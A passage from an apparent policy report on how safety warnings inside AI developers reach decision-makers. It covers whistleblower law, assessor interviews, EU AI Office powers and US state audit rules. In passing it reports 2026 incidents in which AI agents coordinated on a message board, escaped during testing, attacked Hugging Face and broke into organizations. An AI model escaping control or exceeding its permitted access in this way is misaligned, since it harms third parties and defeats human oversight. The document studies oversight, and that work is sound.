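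Fear can also affect which employees come forward. People who are about to leave, or who are already angry with management, risk less by talking. An assessor may therefore hear much more from people who distrust the company in general than from contented employees who noticed one serious problem. Their accounts can be true, but they aren't representative of the staff as a whole.

The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, and the blogger thezvi called clear rules on this a key early test. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argued that the firings could add to the chilling effect of the restrictions in November's agreements. Apollo's published terms state whether employees need approval to talk, but not which topics are off limits once they have it.

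### Protection under American law

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote soon after the dismissals that existing law protects whistleblowers in California who go to the government or report within their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A good argument for his view is that any private group could otherwise invite employees to hand over trade secrets. That argument is weaker for disclosures to an evaluator who has been given access by the company under a confidentiality agreement.

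California's main law on the subject is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety researchers, but a product engineer who happens to notice a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

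Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluator who sees a model hide a few mistakes can't be sure that this qualifies.

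METR, Apollo and other private evaluators aren't on the list of recipients, even if a developer has invited them. Suppose an employee reports a danger to her manager and then to Apollo, and the company fires her. If she proves that the report to her manager contributed to the dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. But it could cite her conversation with Apollo as such a reason.

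She would be safer going to the attorney general, Rob Bonta. He had already sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the week of the firings, according to Nolan.

SB 53 also regulates escalation inside the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an internal process for covered employees to report these dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, excluding anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. An assessor could trace each report from the records of this process to the directors' papers without learning who made it.

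A quarter is a long time in AI development, though. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board only two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An anonymous report filed on the day they found it could have met the quarterly legal deadline and still reached the directors long after the attack.

Congress has not passed a law for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, a wider group than SB 53 does. As introduced, it would protect disclosures to federal officials, Congress and people inside the company,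 so it would not help someone who talks only to a private evaluator.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet. The bill addresses this weakness by also covering a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

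If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has supporters in both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt it.

### Protection under EU law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2, 2026. It protects workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches they learned about through their work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. If a whistleblower then suffers harm at work and sues, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

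One such authority, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the AI Office can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anonymity matters most to employees outside Europe. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin can rely on the Irish law that implements the directive, but one in San Francisco probably couldn't use that law to challenge a dismissal.

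The directive also protects whistleblowers who disclose a breach publicly if they have reported it to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The directive's preamble counts telling a civil society organization as public disclosure. An employee who met either condition might therefore be protected for talking to a nonprofit such as METR, although a court could take a narrower view.

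The directive also lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer gave that job to its embedded evaluator, employees who reported breaches to the evaluator would have the same protection as if they had reported them to the company.

| Who hears the concern | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the company with authority to act | Protected | Protected through the company's reporting channel | Protected |
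| Government | Protected (attorney general and federal authorities) | Protected (competent authorities) | Protected (federal officials and Congress) |
| Press or public | Not protected | Protected on conditions | Not protected |
| Private evaluator | Not protected | Protected if it runs the reporting channel; otherwise possibly, on conditions | Not protected |

### Making interviews safer, and the price

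Because the law gives little protection to someone who talks to a private evaluator, the evaluator and the developer have to write most of that protection into their contract. An important term is who picks the interviewees. If the evaluator chooses from a full staff list, managers can't exclude awkward witnesses. But the choice can also expose people. If the evaluator asks to see one junior engineer from the monitoring team, the engineer's manager may guess why. The evaluator could interview thirty people to hide which five it most wants to hear from, but the other 25 interviews may produce nothing useful.

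Nobody from the company should sit in on the interviews, including its lawyers. Even a helpful briefing from them beforehand, like those some Boeing interviewees received, reminds employees that the lawyers represent the company. But then nobody is there to stop an employee from accidentally revealing a trade secret or legal advice. Employees could bring their own lawyers, though someone would have to pay for them. The company could check the assessor's draft for confidential material afterwards, if the draft doesn't identify the speakers.

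Some employees won't want anyone at work to know they asked for an interview, so they need a private way to reach the assessor. Apollo's terms rule this out for staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved. If a developer agrees to private contact, it should name an acceptable app in advance and say whether people may turn on disappearing messages. The assessor also needs to keep its own dated notes, or it will have no record if someone disputes what the employee said, but a court could order it to hand those notes over. Private contact also makes it harder for the company to detect real leaks, which is a serious drawback when its designs are worth billions.

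Written permission to speak would address the uncertainty that followed the dismissals. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and said its employees should share information with them, except in categories it considered likely to leak, such as model architectures. Employees can follow that rule without guessing, but architectures may be the subject on which outsiders most need information. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were worried about new architectures that could make models harder to monitor, and an Anthropic researcher with the same worry might have to keep the details from METR. A better rule would let staff say that an architecture reduces monitorability, and by how much, without explaining how it works. The company should also promise in the written permission not to punish anyone for a conversation that stays within it.

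Anonymous surveys reach people who would never volunteer for an interview, and can measure how widespread fear is. They work poorly for investigating a particular warning, because the assessor can't ask a follow-up question or check the answer against a record. In a team of six, a detailed answer can also identify the person who wrote it.

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, reduces the risk to respondents. In one version, each employee privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you withheld a safety concern from an outside assessor because you feared the consequences?" Those who get heads answer yes regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. A yes therefore doesn't prove that an employee withheld a concern. If 120 of 200 employees answer yes, about 100 of those answers come from the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly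 100 employees who answered honestly, so the assessor estimates that 20% have withheld a concern. This protection makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 34%, compared with about 14% to 26% if all 200 had answered directly and truthfully.

Former employees can't be fired for what they say, and several of the most informative witnesses to OpenAI's 2023 crisis testified after leaving. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, some have grievances, and they may have money at stake. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A developer that wants credible interviews could release former staff from such agreements and, within agreed limits, from confidentiality duties when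 they talk to its assessors.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang are now former staff. They know how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face investigation and its safety cases, so an assessor would have good reason to interview them. The assessor should check their accounts against OpenAI's records, as with anyone in a dispute with a former employer, and ask OpenAI for its evidence as well.

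## The European Union's code of practice and the AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand information from developers, whereas private evaluators see only what their contracts allow. It can check the answers against the safety and security chapter of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do large-scale harm in the EU.

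### Who is responsible for a risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The eighth comes closest to a standard for internal communication because it commits companies that sign the code to assigning four responsibilities for systemic risk.

A board committee or another independent body should oversee how the company assesses and reduces the risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risk and leading the response to serious incidents, and they delegate parts of this work to operational managers. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not also run research or products. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.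 Companies may divide the work differently, but those that adopt this arrangement are presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

Separating the people who own risks from those who monitor them is a sensible protection against softened warnings. A head of product who wants to launch in March has a reason to play down a bad test result, and the risk officer doesn't. But the fictional company whose break-in result disappeared between a memo and the committee's minutes could have filled all four roles. The commitment doesn't require a dangerous test result to reach the board committee, let alone by a deadline, and the assurance the board receives concerns processes rather than particular findings. The closest provision is a promise of adequate "access to information and knowledge" for the people responsible, in a list of resources that also includes money and computing power.

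Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, for which the chapter offers seven example indicators:

- Leaders explain the safety framework to staff.
- Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework.
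- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The chapter joins these examples with "and/or", so a company needn't show all of them. Only the fifth concerns what happens to a warning after someone raises it. The second would be valuable if a company could prove it, for instance with minutes that record who objected to a release and what answer they got, but the chapter doesn't specify any such proof.

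### Who has signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta didn't sign any of the code, which it called too restrictive, according to TechInformed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list either.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Under Article 55, every provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,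 initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

Signing the code matters especially for escalation, because none of the four duties in Article 55 mentions reporting lines. The AI Office can cite the code's eighth commitment to a signatory. Meta did not sign, so the Office would have to argue that a company can't be assessing and reducing its risks if warnings don't reach decision-makers. That argument is reasonable, but Meta could reply that it manages the same risks in another way. Signing also doesn't reliably show what procedures a company has, since Meta gave the Future of Life Institute the most specific answer about who receives staff reports.

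### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office three main kinds of document.

| Document | When it is due | Useful for studying escalation | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it | Who holds which responsibility; a log of changes | Evidence that people followed it |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | Test results; how the company decided to proceed | The committee's papers; the date each result reached the people who decided |
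| Serious incident report | First version within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Chain of events; causes; related near misses | Warnings that no serious incident followed |

The model report is the most promising of these. It must contain all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe how the company made its decision, including whether outside evaluators' findings informed it. The AI Office gets the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. OpenAI's public governance framework doesn't guarantee that the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations will inform a decision, but a model report should describe what happened for that model.

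Suppose the results section reports 5 break-ins in 20 attempts, which is above the threshold, but the description of the decision mentions no cyber result above it. The AI Office could notice the contradiction just by reading the report, unless the staff who wrote it had worked from the same incomplete papers as the committee. In that case, the result would be missing from both sections.

Companies must also supply at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help a reader judge whether the company has described a test fairly, but if a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples shows it. The AI Office can ask for more, and would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Samples from the listed tests would not reveal a test that the company had left out, however many the Office received.

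A signatory's assessment of its own framework might be more useful than any of the three documents. The signatory must carry out this assessment at least once a year after release and record any failures to follow the framework, with the reasons. A missed escalation should appear there, if anyone noticed it. But the chapter requires companies to submit only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for the assessment.

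Incident reports could reveal ignored warnings, because they must cover the events that led to the incident "directly or indirectly". But a company could in good faith start its account with either the first alert that someone dismissed or the moment an agent broke out. The deadlines also depend on communication inside the company. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company becoming aware of its model's involvement, and the chapter doesn't specify whose awareness counts. If an on-call engineer holds an alert for a week and the company counts from the day a manager heard of it, the regulator gets the report a week late.

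The chapter is strong on record-keeping. Samwald and colleagues warn in the preamble that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they know they need it. Signatories therefore promise to track relevant information in advance and keep the documentation for at least five years. An annual audit could rely on these records.

### What the AI Office can demand

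The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land.

Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request documents and information, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also request corrective measures. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, these include mitigating risks and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. For instance, a company might offer to send every high-severity finding to its board committee within a week.

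Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, while First American paid less than half a million dollars. The Commission can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they leave out. A lawyer answering an Article 91 request therefore has a much stronger reason to ask the evaluators what they found than one answering a nonprofit's questionnaire.

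The powers are narrower when it comes to people and places:

| Evidence | Can the Commission demand it from a model provider? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance documents | Yes | Article 91 |
| Internal messages and drafts | Probably, if it needs them to assess compliance | Article 91, which doesn't name them |
| The model, its weights and source code | Yes, for an evaluation | Article 92 and its implementing rules |
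| Interviews with staff | No express power | None |
| Inspection of premises | No express power | None |

The argument that the European Commission can request internal messages rests on Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers any additional information necessary for assessing compliance. The law firm Orrick (2024) compared this with the Commission's power in competition cases, where similar wording can lead to requests for hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts. Drafts are the best evidence that statements about risk were softened. But the Commission has to state the purpose of each request, and a company could object that a safety team's chat is irrelevant to any duty under the Act. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

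In competition cases the Commission can also take statements and search a company's premises. The articles on general-purpose models contain no such powers, and the Commission didn't add them in its procedural rules of July 2026 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*). Under these rules, investigative steps that restart the five-year limit for fines include requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. In a structured dialogue, a company could send employees to answer questions, but the Commission couldn't insist on hearing from the evaluator who wrote a particular memo.

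The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and EU product law allows such authorities to inspect premises. Those powers are meant for checking products, so they would be an awkward way to find out who had read a test result.

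The procedural rules do allow the Commission to request every level of access to a model that a developer's own employees have. The wording resembles Altman's promise to embedded evaluators, but an official could study the model's weights and still have no right under this rule to read the company's Slack messages. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would show what Commission officials were testing, a protection the private evaluators' published terms don't mention.

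When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture would have many contracts to declare, and METR would have to declare its access agreements. The rules also protect business secrets in the Commission's files, so even a thorough investigation of how a safety warning was lost inside a company might make less information public than Musk's lawsuit did.

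### The requests since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, a Saturday.

One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered transparency and copyright. Some press accounts merge the two. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, as answering questions about safety and security.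 If Mondaq's account is right, most of those companies were answering questions about copyright.

Model providers probably had to answer the AI Office's August requests, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. But Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, and the Act provides for fines when a provider ignores an Article 91 request.

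Accounts also differ on when the AI Office first asked about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report of October 14 that the office had already sent requests about them because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on November 9 that the companies had answered the first, general requests, and that on the previous Friday the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had happened in Europe and which models were involved. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va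 enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and that their replies arrived on November 24.

The contents of those replies aren't public. None of the reported questions concerns who inside either company knew about earlier warnings, although the AI Office could still ask about this.

Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, part of the problem arises before escalation, because staff can't report what nobody has noticed. But OpenAI's responders had noticed the agents' message board two weeks before the attack, so when a company says it didn't know about something, a regulator should ask which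 employees didn't know.

A legal dispute could prevent regulators from pursuing such questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some experts think it applies only to models on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This position makes escalation harder to examine, because the May and June warnings at OpenAI came while the agents were still in testing. The code is more helpful because its signatories, OpenAI among them, promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

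By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no finding, order or fine against any developer under these powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

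### Testing one indicator: the staff survey

A developer might tell the AI Office that 95% of its staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks. This statement matches one of the code's indicators almost word for word, and 95% is probably a better sign than 60% would be.

But most employees never come across a dangerous finding. If 20 of a company's 400 employees run the dangerous tests and read the monitoring alerts, the survey could reach 95% even if all 20 were afraid to speak. Their result would matter far more than the company-wide one.

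People can also feel safe raising concerns in an organization that does little about them. In the annual staff survey of England's National Health Service, the share who say they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice has stayed just above 70%, according to Patient Safety Learning. Yet 38.71% of respondents did not agree that they get feedback about changes made in response to reported errors, near misses and incidents. HSJ, a health-management magazine, reported that only 49.8% were confident their organization would address their concerns. An AI developer whose staff had similar views could truthfully report that most of them were comfortable speaking up.

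A company could also get a good score without trying to mislead anyone. Employees who don't believe the survey is anonymous may skip it or give the safe answer, and those who left after a dispute don't receive it. The wording can also affect the results, as it did when Anthropic offered its researchers no answer lower than "<50%". And a survey about comfort wouldn't detect a case where an evaluator is comfortable telling her manager everything but the manager leaves it out of the committee's papers.

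The survey would provide better support if an outside body ran it and reported the response rate, with separate results for the evaluation, security and monitoring teams. Besides asking about feelings, it could ask whether respondents had a serious concern in the past year, whether they raised it, and whether they learned the outcome. The assessor could then compare the totals with the company's records. If 30 people said they raised a serious concern and the register had 12 entries, the assessor would have good reason to check the register, although several people may have reported the same problem.

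A drill would test communication more directly. With one director's agreement, the assessor could plant a realistic but fictitious test result and see when it reached the safety committee and how it was worded by then. Staff might resent being deceived, and someone might halt an expensive training run because of the result. One success would also prove little, since by the formula for a clean sample it is compatible with a company losing up to 95% of its warnings. But the assessor could compare the committee's version with the original wording, which is rarely available for a real warning.

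The AI Office has no express power to run either exercise at a company that objects, but it could ask for the survey's questions, response rate and results by team. A company that had offered its survey as proof of a healthy risk culture would find it hard to argue that these details weren't necessary for assessing its compliance.

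## Audits and filings under US state law and the White House accord

The EU's AI Office can demand the records behind a developer's safety documents. American states mostly rely on what developers publish about themselves and on short reports filed with a state agency. An Illinois law, however, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Six companies also promised outside audits in a September 2026 White House accord, but nobody can enforce that promise.

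### California and New York

California's SB 53, which protects some safety staff who report dangers, has applied since January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" that depends on transparency. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also explain how the company governs its own use of its models. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out.

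Readers of a framework can judge only its design. But a company that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law, so failing to pass on a warning can be a violation if the framework promised that someone would receive it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to showing its safety committee every dangerous result within five days risks a fine if it misses one. But a commitment qualified by "as available and appropriate", the phrase OpenAI uses about its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, is very hard to violate.

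Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. State officials could still use the summaries to question developers. For example, OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on June 27, 2026, and an official with the company's summary for that quarter could ask whether the people who wrote it had known about the board. The summary does not have to name anyone who received a finding.

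SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Ignorance might therefore be a defense if an executive announced that testing found no dangerous hacking ability, unaware that an evaluator had found one. First American's executives were similarly uninformed, but under the securities rule their ignorance counted against the company. Under SB 53, the attorney general could argue that it isn't reasonable to make such a statement without asking the evaluators, and a court would have to decide. Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

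New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
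| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Public sees | Framework and reports on new models | Framework and reports on new models | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

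Two other California bills concerned the assessors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditor misconduct. Neither version required developers to undergo an audit.

### What the Illinois auditor must find out

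Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Cooley (2026) described it as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk (design, in auditors' terms) to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended (operation).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people have been designated to implement them and given real authority. The auditor must describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Published evaluations of AI models have mostly left out such details.

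Two provisions of the Act should lead an auditor to examine escalation, although the Act has no specific rule on it. First, a developer's framework must cover how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. In the fictional case of the model that broke into a practice network in 5 of 20 attempts, the company's policy required the safety committee to see that result before release. If that policy were part of the framework, an auditor who traced the result from the evaluation log would find a deviation. Second, the Act prohibits misleading statements in much the same words as SB 53, and the audit covers compliance with that prohibition, so an auditor has a reason to check the company's public claims against its records.

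"Substantially" leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. If 29 of 30 results reached the committee, most people would call that substantial compliance, unless the missing result was the only dangerous one.

The audit also covers only one section of the Act. Incident reports and employees' reports of danger come under other sections, so the auditor may not have to check whether anyone acted on an employee's warning. Skadden writes that the audit covers the Act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions only the framework requirements. The Act's wording favors a narrow reading, but an auditor assessing "internal controls" could reasonably ask to see how the company handles staff reports.

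### Access, independence and publication in Illinois

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. Committee minutes, memos and Slack messages could qualify, though the Act doesn't name them.

It also doesn't mention interviews, and a company could argue that its employees aren't "materials". But the Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and asking staff questions is an ordinary audit procedure. An auditor would also struggle to judge whether a senior official has real authority without speaking to anyone at the company. Auditors would do well to settle whether they can interview staff before signing the contract.

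To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These rules make sense for a file describing how to train a model, but they would badly hamper a test of escalation. An auditor comparing thirty test results with thirty sets of committee papers must write down dates and recipients, and will need those notes again if the company disputes the finding.

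Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets this as barring any financial interest besides the fee. On that reading, Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, probably couldn't audit Anthropic. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", and Accenture could argue that the phrase means ownership. The audit provisions also don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer or how long a developer can keep the same auditor.

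Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so it can't remove material just because it is embarrassing. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow. The dates on which a memo reached five executives reveal little about how a model works, so a company would struggle to justify removing them.

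The developer makes the redactions itself, and the Act entitles even state officials who ask for the report only to a redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain full copies sometimes. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the report should still exist if a court later orders the developer to produce it.

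The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. For the smallest company that counts as large under the Act, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. A bad audit report might cost a developer more in lost customers than the fine would.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

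- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and prevent them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
- An independent board committee oversees all this and receives reports from both the internal team and the outside assessor.

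The last layer is the most useful for escalation because directors get reports from both the internal team and the auditor. If the internal team's report omits a broken alarm that the auditor found, the committee can notice the omission. But both reports concern whether the controls work, and a company could satisfy all four layers without ever telling its directors about a particular dangerous result. None of the layers involves publishing the auditor's findings.

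According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the firms under audit will help write the standards. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and might benefit from accreditation rules, though this doesn't invalidate the question.

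The accord allows that its measures may later become law. In the meantime, state law could give it some force. If a signatory publicly claimed that an independent auditor had checked its monitoring when none had, it might break California's rule against misleading statements.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around February 1, 2027. In November, OpenAI linked four assessments to the accord. Apollo's fits the promise to have an outsider assess monitoring, but none of the four covers what the board committee receives.

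### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Congress could replace the state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It came out of a larger draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

That draft would have given auditors stronger rights than Illinois does. Large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to "company records, personnel, and systems", according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The Illinois audit provisions do not use the word "personnel". Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. Under the later bill, "independent verification organizations" would review developers, according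 to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit requirement could therefore disappear before any audit took place. But on December 1, Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill to displace only less stringent state laws. She was also adding audits of recursive self-improvement, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

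The phrase "less stringent" could be hard to apply. A federal audit twice a year with staff interviews would be stricter than the Illinois audit in most respects. But if the federal results stayed confidential, Illinois would be stricter about publication, and lawyers could argue about whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions.

In September, Obernolte hoped the bill would get a committee hearing in November and possibly a vote of the full House in December. It is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Democrats will control from January. Keith expects Frank Pallone to become the committee's chairman (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Both this bill and the AI whistleblower bill will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends.

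### Four levels of assurance

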